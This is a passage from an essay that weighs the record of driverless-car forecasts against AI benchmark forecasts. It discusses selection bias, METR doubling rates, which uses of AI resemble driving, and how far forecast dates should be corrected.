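The predicted dates for driverless cars mostly shared one mistake, and the recent AI forecasts mostly shared one too, so each set counts as little more than one observation. So counting failed driving forecasts against AI forecasts that progress outpaced can't settle the question.

Suppose one view is that forecasts of AI are too slow seven times in ten, and another is that they are too slow and too fast equally often. Driverless cars arrived later than forecast, which is 30% likely on the first view and 50% likely on the second, so they shift the odds 5 to 3 toward the second. The AI benchmarks, where progress was faster than forecast, shift the odds 7 to 5 toward the first view if they are counted as one case. Together, the two cases favor the second view by 25 to 21, which is close to no evidence. One more independent case of faster progress than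 forecast would tip the balance toward the first view. A reader of Brooks's post suggested the board game Go. In 2014, AI experts expected that computers would need at least another ten years to beat the best players, but DeepMind's program beat one of them in 2016.

These calculations assume that nobody chose the cases for their outcomes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders openly chose four "still-unsolved" tasks: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Leaders of the worm project had expected to finish by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. A list chosen this way cannot show how often AI forecasts fail. Driving is still a fairer choice than the worm, because companies and investors spent about $100 billion on it in a decade, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, and anyone listing the most important commercial uses of AI in 2016 would have included it.

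That year, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and he said hospitals should stop training them. Software has become good at reading some scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes more than reading images.

The benchmark forecasts also have a selection problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters prefer questions with clear answers, which leads them to exams. A question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but an AI could pass the exam without being able to do a physicist's job.

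A 2025 METR study found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions. Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double the distance it drove between failures. Over five years, a 20-month doubling gives an eightfold improvement, while a four-month doubling gives one of about 33,000-fold. Driving was the only field in the study measured on real work rather than on a benchmark. METR says that benchmarks are probably easier than real tasks, and that people may choose them in fields where they expect quick progress. Driving's slower progress could therefore come from something special about driving or from real-world work in general, and one example is not enough to tell which.

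### Which uses of AI resemble driving

Driving combines several obstacles that other uses of AI face separately. It requires a machine in the physical world, a mistake can kill someone before anyone corrects it, and companies need official permission.

| Use of AI | Can someone catch a mistake before it does harm? | New machine for each copy? | Official approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Rarely | Yes, a car | In many states |
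| Robots that work among people | Rarely | Yes, a robot | Depends on the job |
| Reading medical scans | Yes, if a doctor also reads them | No | Yes, as a medical device |
| Software for banks or power grids | Often, but a missed fault can be very costly | No | In some industries |
| Ordinary software | Usually, and engineers can reverse the change | No | Rarely |
| Mathematical proofs | Yes, with a proof-checking program | No | No |

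The fastest recent progress has come in the bottom two rows, where a machine can check much of the work immediately and the AI can practice at little expense. AI for home care or surgery would have nearly all of driving's problems, so a forecaster should expect a long period of supervised trials. Medical software has fewer physical obstacles, but like a driverless car on a demonstration drive, it can perform better in tests than in use. Epic, a supplier of hospital records systems, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

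What the case implies depends as much on which AI forecast is being judged as on which industry is used for comparison. Driving is a poor guide to forecasts that AI will speed up AI research, which is mostly software work. But transformative AI would probably also require machines to build, move and care for things. METR notes that the date of full automation depends on the last skills that machines acquire. If those skills resemble driving, full automation will be slow to arrive even if machines acquire the others quickly.

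### What correction the evidence supports

Christiano does not think the driving record should change forecasts of AI much. After losing his bets, he put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at about 30%, and said the experience had made him somewhat more cautious. His main reason for not becoming even more cautious was that the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low, whereas the people he knew in the driverless-car industry had thought his odds on driverless cars were much too high.

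That contrast is weaker than it sounds. He chose the second group partly for their record as forecasters, and people who expect fast progress have lately been more accurate. Many AI researchers also work for companies that gain from predicting early dates, as the carmakers did. Respondents to the broader 2023 survey gave far later dates than the researchers Christiano had in mind. Insiders are still worth consulting, but their agreement is not independent evidence when they read the same results and work for the same few companies.

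For capabilities that a computer can test easily, most forecasters should move their dates earlier. In early 2025, forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. It did so in April 2026, in about a third less time than forecast. The boldest forecasters should move their dates later, because progress has run at 65% to 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which means events take about a third to a half longer than in that scenario. Neither figure justifies moving a date by decades, although the mathematics survey missed by that much.

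In fields that resemble driving, the driving record supports at least doubling the forecast delay between a first working service and a large one. Forecasts by people selling the product need a larger correction. John Zimmer's forecast for Lyft looks likely to take three times as long to come true as he allowed, and Tesla's first driverless taxis took five times as long as the two years Musk gave in December 2015. These factors come from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested them on another technology.

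Suppose an independent analyst forecasts in December 2026 that AI will run a first fully automated hospital pharmacy by the end of 2029, and that most large hospitals will have one two years later. Cutting the time until the first pharmacy by a third moves it to the end of 2028. Doubling the delay between the first pharmacy and wide use, from two years to four, then puts wide use at the end of 2032, a year later than the forecast. The case for doubling the delay is much weaker for a tool that writes hospital reports for doctors to check.

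Sanders is one of the few people in this argument who have said in advance what would change their minds. In 2023 he said his view of AGI would stay the same if, by 2030, driverless taxis were in wide use across the United States but rare elsewhere, and few driverless cars were privately owned. He would expect AGI later if the taxis still struggled with crowded parking lots, and much sooner if they adapted quickly to new countries' roads and rules. At the end of 2026, the first outcome is the closest match. Driverless taxis operate in 15 American metropolitan areas and some Chinese cities, and there is no driverless car that a family can buy and use.
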